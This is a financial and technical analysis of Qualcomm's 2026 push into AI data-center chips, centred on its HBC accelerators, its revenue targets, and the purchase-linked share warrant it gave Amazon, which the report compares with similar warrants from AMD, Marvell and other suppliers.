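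Qualcomm brought forward its forecast for significant data-center revenue by a year, from fiscal 2028 to fiscal 2027, because of HUMAIN and its own progress on the chips. In August 2026 it announced that Adobe was moving AI work onto HUMAIN's platform. But in slides for investors in June 2026, Qualcomm had said that revenue from AI accelerators would start to ramp up in the second half of fiscal 2027, which begins on 29 March 2027. HUMAIN's first systems can therefore have brought in only modest sums in 2026.

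### The roadmap of June 2026

At its Investor Day in New York on 24 June 2026, Qualcomm grouped its data-center products under the name Dragonfly and announced two new ones, the AI300 accelerator and the C1000 processor (Qualcomm, 2026). It also offered custom chips and connectivity products. Its purchase of Alphawave Semi, completed about a quarter ahead of schedule, had strengthened the connectivity products (Qualcomm, 2025).

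| Product | Type | Memory | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI200 | Inference accelerator | LPDDR5X | First deployments in 2026 |
| AI250 | Inference accelerator | First-generation HBC | Samples in mid-2027 |
| AI300 | Inference accelerator | Second-generation HBC | Samples in 2028 |
| C1000 | General-purpose processor | Low-power memory, with HBC as an option | On sale in 2028 |

HBC stands for High Bandwidth Compute, the memory technology that the two later accelerators depend on. Samples are early units that customers test before placing large orders, so large sales usually follow some months later.

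The C1000 serves the same purpose as Centriq but has a different design. It has more than 250 Oryon cores, spread over several dies in one package and designed to run at more than 5 gigahertz. Qualcomm plans separate versions for running AI agents, handling general cloud work and feeding data to AI accelerators. Based on a comparison of specifications with existing server processors, the company estimates that the C1000 will deliver more than twice the performance per watt of its competitors. However, it will compete with newer processors when it arrives in 2028.

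This time Qualcomm had a large customer before it had a chip. On the same day, Qualcomm and Meta announced an agreement covering several generations of processors, with the C1000 due to enter production in the second half of 2028 (Qualcomm, 2026). Neither company disclosed a quantity or a value. Meta writes most of its own software, so it is the kind of customer Amon had wanted to limit the server business to in 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described the processors as an addition to the company's "other compute investments".

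In July 2026 Amon described Project Solara, Qualcomm's joint effort with Microsoft on a platform that runs from the chip to the cloud and serves office devices built around AI agents. He did not present it as an order for server chips. Microsoft had also demonstrated its software on Centriq in 2017, but the product still failed.

On 29 July Qualcomm also completed its purchase of Modular, whose software lets developers run AI models on chips from different makers. Amon said he wanted to move the industry from closed AI software to open systems. As a newcomer, Qualcomm also has a practical need for this change, because Nvidia's CUDA software ties AI developers to Nvidia much as x86 programs once tied server buyers to Intel.

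### How High Bandwidth Compute works

HBC is Qualcomm's attempt to speed up decode, which is limited by memory bandwidth. For example, to write one token with a model that has 70 billion one-byte weights, a chip has to read all 70 gigabytes. At 7 terabytes per second, this takes 10 milliseconds, so the chip can write at most 100 tokens per second for one user.

In a conventional AI chip, every weight has to travel from an HBM stack across the package to the processor's edge. The length of that edge limits the number of wires, and moving each bit uses energy.

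Qualcomm bonds computing circuits and memory together in a single three-dimensional stack. In a stack of this kind, the connections can run vertically across the whole face of the chip instead of along one edge, and each of them is much shorter. A single step of the calculation then goes as follows:

1. The processor sends the stack a column of numbers that represents the current token.
2. The circuits in the stack read the weights directly from the adjoining memory.
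3. They multiply each row of weights by the column and add up the products.
4. They send the totals back, and the processor prepares the column for the next step.

The saving comes from keeping most of the data movement inside the stack. A typical weight matrix in a model of this size has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67 million weights. The stack receives 8,192 numbers and returns 8,192, so for every number that crosses its boundary, about 4,100 weights travel only the short distance from the memory to the circuits next to it.

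Qualcomm expects the AI250 to reach 133 terabytes per second per card, which it describes as 18 times the AI200's effective bandwidth. It expects the AI300 to reach 54 times the AI200's. The table shows the maximum speed these figures allow for one user. The last column also accounts for the 42.9-gigabyte cache for a text of 128,000 tokens.

| Card | Bandwidth | Time to read the weights | Most tokens per second, short text | Most tokens per second, 128,000 tokens |
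|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI200 | about 7.4 TB per second | 9.5 milliseconds | 106 | 65 |
| AI250 | 133 TB per second | 0.53 milliseconds | 1,900 | 1,180 |
| AI300 | about 400 TB per second | 0.18 milliseconds | 5,700 | 3,530 |

Actual speeds will be well below these limits. A model of this type has 80 layers, which must run one after another. At 1,900 tokens per second, each layer would have less than 7 microseconds, including the time to collect results from every stack and send them out again. Cerebras has the same difficulty, and its claimed gain in speed is far smaller than its gain in bandwidth. The limits also assume that the model fits into the card's HBC memory, but Qualcomm has not said how much the card has. Qualcomm also calls its bandwidth figure "effective" without defining the term, which is another reason for caution.

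Stacking exposes the memory to heat from the computing circuits. This type of memory loses its contents faster when hot, so the chip has to refresh it more often. A fault in either part can also spoil the whole stack. Qualcomm says its experience with low-power chips and its relationships with suppliers help it manage the complexity.

### The claims per watt

Qualcomm's main claim for HBC is that it is designed to provide six times as much bandwidth per watt as HBM. Decode for one user is limited by memory bandwidth, so this would allow up to six times as many tokens for the same electricity, as long as nothing else slows the system down. The gain would shrink with large batches of short texts, where arithmetic matters more. Long texts would preserve more of it because reading their caches is still limited by memory bandwidth.

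Qualcomm compared its own design with the published specifications of competing products, adjusted to the level of a single card. It did not compare measured speeds on a model or name the competitors. The AI250's implied power use depends heavily on which competitor Qualcomm chose. The AI250's planned bandwidth is about 17 times that of the B200, so a sixfold gain per watt over the B200 would mean that the AI250 card uses almost three times as much power. Against a newer card with more bandwidth, the power figures would be closer.

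Qualcomm expects the AI300 to deliver four to eight times the performance per watt of existing GPU systems, but this figure again refers to memory bandwidth per watt per card. It also claims 200 times as much memory capacity per watt as SRAM, the on-chip memory that Cerebras uses, measured per rack rather than per card. HBC would thus fall between HBM and SRAM, with more bandwidth than HBM and far more capacity than SRAM. Qualcomm is aiming the AI300 at data centers that run prefill and decode on separate machines, as AWS plans to do with Trainium and Cerebras.

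By August 2026, nobody outside Qualcomm could have checked these claims on a working product. On the July call, Amon said Qualcomm had taped out first-generation HBC, meaning it had sent the finished design for manufacture. He expected to demonstrate the performance of actual silicon "in the coming quarters". He said many potential customers wanted to see how the chips performed before deciding, and that this applied to the C1000 as well.

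### The revenue targets

At the Investor Day, Qualcomm nevertheless set data-center revenue targets of $5 billion for fiscal 2027 and more than $15 billion for fiscal 2029, up from an estimated $0.3 billion in fiscal 2026. It also raised its fiscal 2029 revenue target for all non-phone chips from $22 billion to $40 billion (Qualcomm, 2026). Data centers account for most of the increase, and phones would fall to about a third of chip revenue.

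Connectivity was to bring in revenue first, in fiscal 2026, followed by custom chips in the December quarter of 2026, AI accelerators in the second half of fiscal 2027 and processors in the second half of fiscal 2028. The $5 billion for fiscal 2027 therefore depended mainly on custom chips. Qualcomm told investors that two hyperscalers would each account for more than $1 billion of it.

Palkhiwala said in July that custom chips would have a "significantly lower" gross margin than the usual 48–50%, and that they would reduce the average for all Qualcomm's chips by 1.5 to 2 percentage points. Qualcomm's forecasts imply total chip revenue of about $40 billion in fiscal 2027, so data-center chips would make up about an eighth. To lower the average that much, their margin would have to be roughly 12 to 16 points below that of the other chips, which would put it in the 30s.

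Qualcomm still expects custom chips to raise the chip division's operating margin, which is calculated after research and administrative spending. This can happen if the chips need little of that spending, for example because the customer does much of the design or pays for it. The accelerators and the C1000 need a lot of it relative to their sales in fiscal 2027, because Qualcomm has to pay for their development before they sell in volume.

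The $5 billion target for fiscal 2027 had firmer support than the $15 billion target for fiscal 2029. By July 2026 Qualcomm had purchase orders from both custom-chip customers. To reach the later target, Amon was counting on further generations of custom chips and on sales of the HBC accelerators and the C1000. Meta was the only large buyer that had publicly committed to either of those two products.

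### The unnamed hyperscalers

Investors had known for about a year that Qualcomm was talking to a hyperscaler. On the November 2025 call, the analyst Joshua Buchalter recalled that the company had mentioned such an engagement in July. Amon replied that Qualcomm had been "in discussion with a hyperscaler" and was very pleased with the outcome, but he put off giving details until 2026.

In April 2026 Qualcomm said the product was a custom chip for "a leading hyperscaler" and was on track for first shipments later in the year. This ruled out a simple sale of AI200 cards. By the Investor Day in June, Qualcomm had two such customers.

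Wells Fargo guessed that month that the leading one was AWS. According to Zafar, its analysts cited Amon's hints about a large cloud company and the fact that AWS already offered Qualcomm's AI 100 chips. They also thought cheaper inference fitted Amazon's habit of using its own silicon to protect its margins. The guess about Amazon was sound, but the evidence was thin. AWS had rented out the older cards since 2023, which showed little more than that the two companies could work together. The bank identified the cards as the AI100 Ultra, but AWS's notice specifies the Standard version. Zafar's article also moves between custom chips and the AI200, a merchant product, as though a customer for one would also buy the other.

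On 29 July Palkhiwala described both customers as "global scale hyperscalers". Qualcomm had their purchase orders, had started wafer production and expected revenue from both in the December quarter. Production begins only after the design is complete, so engineers must have been working on these chips well before the summer of 2026.

Later in the call, a Bank of America analyst asked whether American restrictions on trade with China could affect the data-center business. Amon said the company's current engagements were not restricted, and he compared Qualcomm with other companies "providing solutions for China". His answer left open the possibility that one of the two hyperscalers was Chinese. Qualcomm had named neither by the end of August.

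## How suppliers came to offer shares for orders, up to August 2026

By the summer of 2026, several chip companies had given warrants to large customers to win their orders. Amazon had been collecting warrants from suppliers for ten years, at first outside the chip industry. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal found that Amazon had obtained them from at least a dozen listed companies and more than 75 private ones, according to Engadget's *Amazon reportedly pressuring suppliers for a discounted stake in their businesses*. The suppliers ranged from call centers to aircraft-leasing companies, and some of the deals made Amazon one of a supplier's largest shareholders.

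### Amazon's earlier warrants

The table lists six warrants that suppliers gave Amazon before the Qualcomm agreement. Most or all of the shares in each warrant vest as Amazon pays for the supplier's products.

| Supplier and date | Shares | Exercise price | Purchases needed for full vesting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plug Power, April 2017 | 55.3 million | $1.19 for the first 34.9 million | $600 million |
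| Credo, December 2021 | 4.1 million | $10.74 | $201 million |
| Plug Power, August 2022 | 16 million | $22.98 for the first 9 million | $2.1 billion |
| Marvell, December 2024 | 4.2 million | $87.77 | Not disclosed |
| Marvell, December 2025 | 1.0 million | $87.00 | Not disclosed |
| Astera Labs, early 2026 | 3.3 million | $142.82 | $6.5 billion |

Amazon's two warrants from Plug Power, which makes hydrogen fuel cells for forklifts, turned out differently. In 2017 Plug Power set the first exercise price at its average share price over the previous thirty trading days (Plug Power, 2017). Once the first 34.9 million shares had vested, it was to set a new price for the other 20.4 million, again based on the market price. Amazon later exercised the first 34.9 million, according to Plug Power's *Stock Compensation Disclosure*, but had not exercised the rest by the end of 2025. On 31 December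 2020 Plug Power waived the remaining vesting conditions, so the last portion vested immediately.

The 2022 warrant accompanied an agreement for Amazon to buy hydrogen fuel until August 2029. By the end of 2025, almost halfway through the term, only 3.5 million of the 16 million shares had vested, and one million of those had vested on the day Plug Power issued the warrant. Amazon had exercised none of them. Vesting was much slower than one would have expected in 2022 if the $2.1 billion had been an order.

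A customer may never exercise a warrant, even after the shares vest. Walmart received a Plug Power warrant of the same size in 2017, and in December 2025 it gave up the right to buy 34.6 million vested shares in an agreement that also gave it limited access to Plug Power's technology.

Credo's business is much closer to Qualcomm's, since it sells cables, SerDes and optical DSPs for data centers. Amazon's warrant for Credo shares vested slowly at first. According to the *Revenue Recognition* note in Credo's accounts, 1.1 million shares had vested by April 2024 and all 4.1 million by May 2025. Credo valued the warrant at $4.65 a share at grant, or about $19 million, equivalent to a 9.5% discount on $201 million of purchases. In September 2025, when William Blair's *Credo Technology Group Holding Ltd Initiation* appeared, Credo's shares stood at $164.42. If Amazon still held the whole warrant,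 its gain was about $630 million, more than three times what it had to spend on Credo's products.

Amazon also did well from Air Transport Services Group (ATSG), a cargo airline. Amazon exercised warrants from 2016 and 2018 to buy 13.5 million shares at $9.73 each, as MRO Global's *Amazon Air takes stake in ATSG* reports. In April 2025 an investor bought the whole airline for $22.50 a share. Amazon's *SEC Form 4* (2025) records that Amazon then held 12.7 million shares, for which it received about $287 million. It also held warrants over another 24.7 million shares, with exercise prices between $12.97 and $21.53. The takeover caused any unvested warrants to vest, and at $22.50 a share all 24.7 million were worth about $57 million after deducting the exercise price.

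By 2024 Amazon was making the same kind of arrangement with the suppliers of its AI data centers. Its five-year agreement with Marvell in December 2024 included a warrant for Marvell shares, about 3.9 million of which vest according to Marvell's revenue from Amazon through 5 January 2030. Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2024) ties 2.7 million of those shares to custom AI products and 1.2 million to everything else. A year later Marvell agreed to buy Celestial AI, a maker of optical links for chips, and gave Amazon a second warrant that vests only as Amazon buys Celestial's "photonic fabric" products, according to Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2025).

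Shares in Astera Labs, which makes connectivity chips, fell about 20% the morning after it disclosed its warrant, even though the quarterly results it released at the same time beat expectations. iTiger's *Why Amazon's $6.5 billion chip deal with Astera Labs* attributes the fall to concern about profit margins and dependence on a few customers.

### The large AI warrants

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, used the idea on a much larger scale. In October 2025 it gave OpenAI a warrant to buy 160 million shares at one cent each, and in February 2026 it gave Meta another on almost the same terms. Each warrant covers about a tenth of AMD's existing shares. Marvell followed in August 2026 with a warrant for Google.

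| | AMD and OpenAI | AMD and Meta | Marvell and Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of warrant | 5 October 2025 | 23 February 2026 | 18 August 2026 |
| Shares | 160 million | 160 million | 59 million |
| Exercise price | $0.01 | $0.01 | $206.58 |
| Purchases needed for full vesting | 6 gigawatts of GPUs | 6 gigawatts of GPUs | $120 billion of custom products |
| Share price needed for the last portion | $600 | $600 | None disclosed |
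| Expiry | 5 October 2030 | 23 February 2031 | 18 August 2033 |

OpenAI committed to buying only the first of its six gigawatts, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025). The first portion of the warrant vests after AMD delivers that gigawatt, and later portions vest as purchases grow and AMD's share price reaches a series of targets. OpenAI must meet further technical and commercial conditions before it can exercise the vested portions. AMD redacted the vesting schedule in the published version, so outsiders cannot tell how many shares vest at each step. Purchases by approved third parties also count, so OpenAI may earn shares when, for example, an approved data-center company buys AMD's chips and rents them to OpenAI.

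Meta's warrant also starts to vest with the first gigawatt, according to Boardroom Alpha. MarketBeat reports that AMD's chief financial officer, Jean Hu, expected "significant double-digit billions of dollars per gigawatt" from the deal. *Story Stocks*, a market commentary, gives an estimate of $60 billion to $100 billion over five years for all six gigawatts.

Google's terms are simpler and more open. Marvell's *Form 8-K* (2026) divides almost all of the warrant into 240 equal portions, and one vests for each $500 million of revenue from the custom products in the agreement. These include inference chips, network and storage controllers, and "near-memory compute", which is Qualcomm's general approach with HBC. Marvell describes Google's purchases as "discretionary", so Google can stop buying at any point and keep the shares that have vested. Another 1.4 million shares vest over the first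 year whatever Google buys.

### Why the exercise price matters

AMD's warrant is worth almost as much as the shares themselves. At $200 a share, 160 million fully vested shares would be worth $32 billion, and OpenAI would pay only $1.6 million for them. If AMD had set the exercise price at $200, OpenAI would gain nothing by exercising until the shares rose above $200.

Under the terms, OpenAI can give up part of the warrant instead of paying cash. It then receives X = Y(A − B)/A shares, where Y is the number of shares for which it exercises the warrant, A is the market price and B is the exercise price. If it exercised the warrant for all 160 million shares at one cent each when the market price was $200, it would give up 8,000 shares and receive 159,992,000. If the exercise price were $200 instead, it would receive none at that market price and about 53 million if the market price rose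 to $300.

A warrant whose exercise price equals the current share price still has some value on the first day, because its holder can wait years to see whether the shares rise. Credo set its exercise price at its estimate of what its shares were worth. It valued the warrant at 43% of the share price, assuming seven years to run and volatility of 40% a year. It used the Black–Scholes formula, a standard method based on the share price, the exercise price, the time left, the interest rate and volatility, which is how much the share price usually fluctuates. A warrant with a one-cent exercise price and no other conditions would be worth almost 100% of the share price. AMD's warrants are worth less than that because part of each one vests only if AMD's shares rise enough.

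The difference is large relative to the purchases. Webull puts Marvell's share price at roughly $234 on the morning after Marvell issued Google's warrant, about $27 above the exercise price. Each portion of the warrant contains about 240,000 shares, so Google's immediate gain on $500 million of purchases would be about $6.6 million, or 1.3%. If Google's warrant, like Credo's, were worth 43% of the share price, the discount would be closer to 5%. For Meta, $32 billion of AMD shares would equal a third to a half of the estimated $60 billion to $100 billion of purchases. Qualcomm's warrant to Amazon, with its exercise price of $161.26, is much more like Marvell's than AMD's.

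The exercise price also affects how much the supplier receives. If Google pays cash for all its Marvell shares, Marvell will receive $12.2 billion, while AMD would receive almost nothing for its own shares.

### The case against circular deals

Critics call many AI deals circular because the money or shares a supplier hands out return to it as sales. AMD's agreement with OpenAI could work this way. When OpenAI buys chips, AMD's revenue grows and investors bid up its shares. As the share price reaches set targets, parts of OpenAI's warrant vest. AMD's terms place few limits on trading the shares, so OpenAI can sell them and spend the proceeds on more AMD chips, which brings the next portion closer to vesting. If AMD's share price reached $600, the full 160 million shares would be worth $96 billion. That is close to the highest estimate of what Meta will pay for the same number of gigawatts,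 so AMD's other shareholders would in effect have paid for most of OpenAI's chips.

A second complaint is that the announcements make demand look stronger than it is. When AMD announced the Meta deal, its shares rose more than 9% before the market opened, according to Fortune's *Meta signs AI chips deal that could go up to $100 billion* (2026). Reports of Marvell's Google agreement likewise featured the $120 billion, which SiliconANGLE described as revenue that Marvell said the deal "could bring in". But a week later Marvell told investors that its earlier target already included revenue from these products through fiscal 2028, according to INDmoney's *Marvell Q2 Earnings Analysis*. The warrant therefore made the existing forecast for those years more credible but did not raise it.

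Supporters usually reply that shares vest only with purchases, so a customer that buys less receives fewer. AMD's warrant to OpenAI also cancels any unvested shares when it expires or if AMD ends the supply agreement because OpenAI breached it. Supporters also see a benefit in giving the two companies a common interest. Bloomberg's *Marvell's AI Momentum Bolstered by Design Wins, New Contracts* (2024) argues that Marvell's 2024 warrant to Amazon does this and encourages AWS to buy more of Marvell's products.

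When a supplier lends to its customer or invests in it, the supplier pays out cash first, and the customer may use it to buy the supplier's products. If the customer then fails, the supplier loses that money as well as its future sales. With a purchase-linked warrant, by contrast, the customer has to find the money for the chips before the supplier gives up any shares. ABI Research's *AMD Expands Partnership with Meta on 6 GW* makes this distinction between AMD's deals and Nvidia's, in which Nvidia took stakes in its customers.

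The reply is mostly right, but it overstates how strict the conditions are. Plug Power waived its conditions in 2020, and the takeover of ATSG removed any that remained in that deal. About 2% of the shares offered to Google vest with time alone. A supplier that depends on one customer may also find it hard to insist on the original terms when purchases fall behind.

The criticism that suppliers buy revenue with shares is largely correct. The text of AMD's warrant calls it a "material inducement" to sign the supply agreement, and AMD and its customer agreed to treat it as a sales discount for tax purposes. Suppliers record part of this cost as contra-revenue, an amount they deduct from reported sales because they gave the customer something of value. But the deduction can be far smaller than the customer's eventual gain. Credo deducted about $18 million over three years for a warrant that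 would have brought Amazon about $630 million at the September 2025 share price. Credo's shareholders bore the rest through the dilution of their holdings, although most of them had made large gains by then.

The complaint about demand is strongest when people treat the purchases needed for full vesting as orders, because OpenAI had committed to only one gigawatt out of six and Google's purchases are discretionary. The claim that the warrants create demand from nothing is weaker. Amazon, Google and Meta have large businesses that pay for their data centers, and they would buy AI chips from some supplier anyway. OpenAI depends much more on outside money, so AMD's shares could make a real difference to how many chips it can afford.

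Some suppliers also buy from Amazon. Marvell agreed to use AWS's cloud services in 2024, and Qualcomm did the same in September 2026, which led Futurum to call the Qualcomm agreement part of a "circular commerce structure". The services are for designing chips and will probably cost far less than the chips Amazon might buy.

For a large customer that can fund its own purchases, a warrant mainly affects which supplier it chooses. Futurum points out that Amazon's warrant makes it slightly more expensive for AWS to buy elsewhere, because money spent with other companies doesn't count toward earning Qualcomm shares. An order won with a warrant is therefore weaker evidence than a full-price order that the customer prefers the chip.

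## The announcement and filing of 8 September 2026

Qualcomm announced its agreement with Amazon on Tuesday 8 September, three weeks after Marvell issued its warrant to Google. Qualcomm described the technology in a press release and disclosed the warrant in a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Its chief financial officer, Palkhiwala, discussed the agreement at an investor conference the same day. Journalists combined these three sources in different ways, and some reported an upper limit in the warrant as if it were an order for chips.

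### The press release

In the release, Qualcomm described a "multi-generation collaboration" on custom chips and optical connections. It said little about the chips except that they are for large AI data centers and that the companies are working together on inference. It gave more detail on the optics, naming two of its own technologies, SerDes and optical DSPs, and a speed of up to 1.6T.

Qualcomm's release did not name a product, mention the warrant or give any sum of money, including the price of the chips. It also did not say how many chips Amazon would buy, for which data centers or from what date. The words "supply", "purchase" and "order" do not appear in it, so someone who read only the release could have taken the agreement for a joint research project.

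Amazon contributed a quotation from Prasad Kalyanaraman, a vice president of AWS, who said the work "builds on a strong foundation of partnership". He gave no examples, but AWS had been renting out servers with Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 cards since 2023. He also said the work would make AWS's infrastructure faster, more efficient and more cost-effective, but did not say how the new chips would fit alongside Trainium.

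### The 8-K filing

Companies listed in the United States use a Form 8-K to tell investors about an important event, usually within four business days. TMTPost's Chinese-language article *高通将向亚马逊发行至多2500万股股票的认股权证* gives one of the fullest accounts of Qualcomm's filing. It lists the parties as Qualcomm, its subsidiary Qualcomm Technologies and some of their affiliates on one side, and Amazon Data Services and some of its affiliates on the other.

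TMTPost reports that Amazon earns the right to buy shares by signing certain commercial arrangements, placing binding orders and making purchases. Purchases of server chips, technology, systems or manufacturing services count, up to $60 billion in payments over the life of the warrant. Amazon's initial purchase commitments caused 3.75 million of the 25 million shares to vest immediately. The warrant gives Amazon no vote at Qualcomm's shareholder meetings.

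Unlike the press release, the list of purchases includes complete systems and manufacturing services. It does not name optical parts, although "technology" or "systems" could cover them. Press accounts of the filing do not give the size of the initial commitments, product names, unit prices or delivery dates.

### Palkhiwala's remarks

Palkhiwala, who is also chief operating officer, spoke at Goldman Sachs's Communacopia + Technology conference. Fierce Network quotes him as calling the agreement "really a landmark deal for us in the data center business". He said it consisted of a commercial arrangement, under which Qualcomm provides several generations of several products, and the warrant, with potential revenue of up to $60 billion over time.

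He also gave the first information about timing, saying, "We'll start having revenue with Amazon starting the December quarter ..." That quarter began on 28 September, less than three weeks later. He must have meant revenue from the new agreement, because Amazon had used Qualcomm's hardware for years.

The timing matches what Qualcomm told investors in July about its two unnamed custom-chip customers, so Amazon is very probably one of them. Futurum drew the same inference, but Qualcomm did not confirm it in the press release.

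The table sets out what each source disclosed. The entries for the filing and the conference rely on press accounts.

| | Press release | 8-K filing | Palkhiwala |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Custom chips for inference, optical links | Server chips, technology, systems, manufacturing services | Several products over several generations |
| Money | None | Up to $60 billion of payments that count toward vesting | Up to $60 billion of potential revenue |
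| Warrant | Not mentioned | Main terms | Mentioned |
| Start of production | Not mentioned | None reported | Already under way |
| First revenue | Not mentioned | None reported | December quarter of 2026 |
| Product names, unit volumes, prices, sites | None | None reported | None reported |

### What the $60 billion means

Amazon's purchases from Qualcomm earn it more shares until its payments total $60 billion. The reported terms don't oblige Amazon to keep buying. If it stopped after buying $10 billion of products, it would forgo the shares tied to later purchases. It could also spend more than $60 billion, but the extra would earn it no shares.

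Amazon made some binding commitments at the start, but outsiders cannot work out their size from the shares that vested. The 3.75 million shares are 15% of the total, and 15% of $60 billion is $9 billion. That estimate would be correct only if every share required the same amount of purchases, but Amazon also earns shares by signing agreements and placing orders.

Several reports made the $60 billion figure sound firmer than it is. In *Qualcomm Strikes Major Amazon AWS Deal For Custom AI Data Center Chips*, Lilly (2026) wrote that Amazon "commits up to $60 billion in hardware purchases through 2036". Reuters first wrote that Amazon would receive the right to about $4 billion of shares "in exchange for $60 billion in business", which implied that it had promised the whole amount. In a later version of the story, Reuters wrote that Amazon "could buy up to $60 billion" of chips and related products,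 which fits the filing. The phrase "$60 Billion Purchase Milestones" in the headline of CircleID's *Amazon Taps Qualcomm for AI Chips and Optical Data Center Networking* also fits it.

The warrant lets Amazon buy Qualcomm shares on the condition that it buys chips. Manufacturing Dive made a different mistake when it described the warrant as allowing Amazon to buy at most $60 billion of Qualcomm's products.

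Other outlets put a much smaller number in the headline. *Qualcomm signs $4 billion "multi-generational" data center and AI deal with AWS*, by Hale (2026), presents $4 billion as the size of the deal. That figure is 25 million shares multiplied by the exercise price of $161.26, or $4.03 billion. It is what Amazon would pay Qualcomm if all the shares vested and Amazon bought them with cash, and is unrelated to the price of the chips.

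A right to buy $4 billion of shares for $4 billion is worth much less than $4 billion, but Stanciuc (2026), *Qualcomm hands Amazon $4B of warrants to build custom silicon for AWS*, gives the same number as the value of what Qualcomm gave away. Amazon invested nothing in Qualcomm's shares by receiving the warrant, although OODA Loop's *Qualcomm issues Amazon warrants to acquire $4 billion worth of chipmaker's stock* refers to a "total investment of $4 billion". Amazon may never pay the money, because the terms also let it exercise the warrant without cash and take fewer shares.

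### The scale of the figure

Spread evenly over ten years, the $60 billion maximum is $6 billion a year. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for that year, of which $6 billion is less than 3%. The full $60 billion is slightly more than the $53.1 billion of capital spending Amazon made in the second quarter of 2026.

The sum is much larger relative to Qualcomm's revenue, which totaled about $44 billion over the four quarters to June 2026. Revenue was $11.3 billion in the September quarter of 2025 and about $12.3 billion in the December quarter, according to Qualcomm's accounts. It then fell to $10.6 billion in the March quarter of 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Qualcomm Q2 Earnings Call Highlights* (2026), and to $9.9 billion in the June quarter.

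| Compared with | Amount | $6 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's planned capital spending, 2026 | about $220 billion | 2.7% |
| Qualcomm's revenue, four quarters to June 2026 | about $44 billion | 14% |
| Qualcomm's data-center target, fiscal 2029 | more than $15 billion | at most 40% |
| Qualcomm's data-center target, fiscal 2027 | $5 billion | 120% |

Purchases are unlikely to be spread evenly, because Qualcomm has only begun to make the first chips. If Amazon spends, say, $1.5 billion in the first year, it would have to average $6.5 billion in each of the next nine to reach the maximum. The agreement would then depend mostly on later generations of chips, which Amazon can judge after using the first.

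### Qualcomm's use of Amazon's cloud

In the same press release, Qualcomm said it planned to "deepen its use" of AWS for electronic design automation (EDA), the software engineers use to design and check chips, to shorten its design cycles.

Much of this work suits rented computers. To verify a design, engineers run a very large number of separate simulations, each testing the circuits under different conditions, and many machines can share the work at the same time. The need for computing rises sharply in the last months before a design goes to the foundry, then drops. A company that owns enough machines for the peak will leave many of them idle for the rest of the project, while a cloud customer pays for machines only when it needs them.

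Qualcomm also named Amazon Bedrock, which provides access to AI models, so it seems to want AI to help with the design work itself. It did not list the tasks, but the obvious ones are drafting RTL, writing tests and finding the cause of a failed simulation. Futurum reports that AI-driven design has been shortening schedules with tools from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, the main suppliers of EDA software.

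Qualcomm gave no target for how much faster its designs would become and did not say how much it would spend with AWS. The wording shows that Qualcomm was already an AWS customer. It described its further use of AWS as a plan, and none of the published terms link that plan to the warrant.

### The first reaction

Qualcomm's shares rose more than 7% in early trading, according to the first Reuters story. The gain later shrank, with Reuters putting it at more than 3% and OODA Loop at 4%. Before the announcement, the shares were down about 1% for the year because an August recovery had not quite made up for losses caused by weak phone sales.

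Qualcomm had 1,050 million shares outstanding in late July (Qualcomm, 2026). At the exercise price they were worth about $169 billion, so a 4% rise would add almost $7 billion to the company's value. At a gross margin of 35%, within the range Qualcomm's July guidance implied for custom chips, $60 billion of sales over ten years would bring $21 billion of gross profit, before research costs and tax. Investors welcomed the news, but the size of the rise gives no reason to think they treated the $60 billion as certain.

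Bob O'Donnell of the research firm TECHnalysis told Reuters that the agreement was "exactly the kind of development that Qualcomm needed" to make its data-center targets believable. He also liked the combination of computing chips and optics. Reuters did not say whether his firm works for Amazon or Qualcomm.

Daniel Newman of Futurum was more enthusiastic. "Amazon does not take equity in a vendor it plans to test-drive," he told Fierce Network. Amazon's record with other suppliers is evidence against this. It had collected warrants from dozens of them by 2021, and more than three years after it received its second Plug Power warrant, less than a quarter of the shares covered by that warrant had vested. A warrant costs Amazon little to accept, and it can wait to see how the products perform before it buys many of them.

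Newman also pointed out that the $60 billion is four times Qualcomm's data-center revenue target for fiscal 2029, but the $60 billion covers ten years of possible purchases, while the target covers one year. Averaged over the ten years, annual purchases would be at most 40% of the target.

He added that investors could now "stop mourning Apple". If Amazon bought at the maximum rate, which it has not promised to do, its $6 billion a year would come close to replacing the $7.5 billion or so of revenue that Apple brought in during fiscal 2026. But at a 35% margin, the custom chips would earn $2.1 billion of gross profit, compared with about $3.7 billion for the phone chips sold to Apple if they had Qualcomm's average margin.

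NAND Research's *Qualcomm AWS Deal* assessed the agreement favorably because the warrant, unlike an ordinary order, gives AWS an incentive to reach the purchase thresholds. It also called the agreement the first commercial payoff from buying Alphawave. That is doubtful because, according to Futurum, Qualcomm had already told investors that products Alphawave had sold to hyperscalers were going into production.

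Futurum's own written analysis was more cautious than Newman's remarks. The firm called the agreement the strongest sign so far that Qualcomm's data-center plan was working, and counted AWS as the third large American cloud company to back it, after Meta and Microsoft. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said at Qualcomm's Investor Day that Azure would use Qualcomm's HBC accelerator.

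But Futurum also warned that Amazon habitually buys from several suppliers at once, and that nobody had independently tested Qualcomm's performance claims. It saw a conflict of interest too, because Qualcomm wants to design chips for cloud companies while selling accelerators that compete with theirs. Broadcom and Marvell have deliberately avoided doing both. Amazon, for example, rents out its Trainium chips to the kind of customer that might otherwise use Qualcomm's AI200.

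Futurum discloses that it does or has done research and advisory work for many technology companies, including those in its article, but does not say which are current clients. The analyst reports owning no shares in any of them. Fierce Network quoted Newman without mentioning these ties. Reuters reported a broader objection from some investors, whom it did not name, that chipmakers and their customers were becoming too financially entangled as more suppliers offered shares in exchange for future orders.

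## How Amazon's warrant works: vesting, value and accounting

How closely the warrant ties Amazon to Qualcomm depends on its value to Amazon and what Amazon must do to earn it. Qualcomm issued the warrant to an Amazon subsidiary, Amazon.com NV Investment Holdings, on 3 September 2026, five days before the announcement, according to Inversor Latam's *Qualcomm emitió un warrant a Amazon* (2026). The table gives the warrant's main terms from Qualcomm's 8-K filing, as TMTPost reports them.

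| Term | Detail |
|---|---|
| Shares | Up to 25 million |
| Exercise price | $161.26 a share |
| Expiry | 3 September 2036 |
| Vested at issue | 3.75 million shares (15%) |
| Unvested at issue | 21.25 million shares (85%) |
| Payments that count toward vesting | Up to $60 billion |
| Exercise without cash | Allowed |
| Votes and other shareholder rights | None for holding the warrant |

### Earning the remaining shares

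Amazon earns its shares through agreements, binding orders and purchases, which can be years apart. Amazon might sign a contract for a new generation of chips, order the chips after testing samples, and pay as Qualcomm delivers them.

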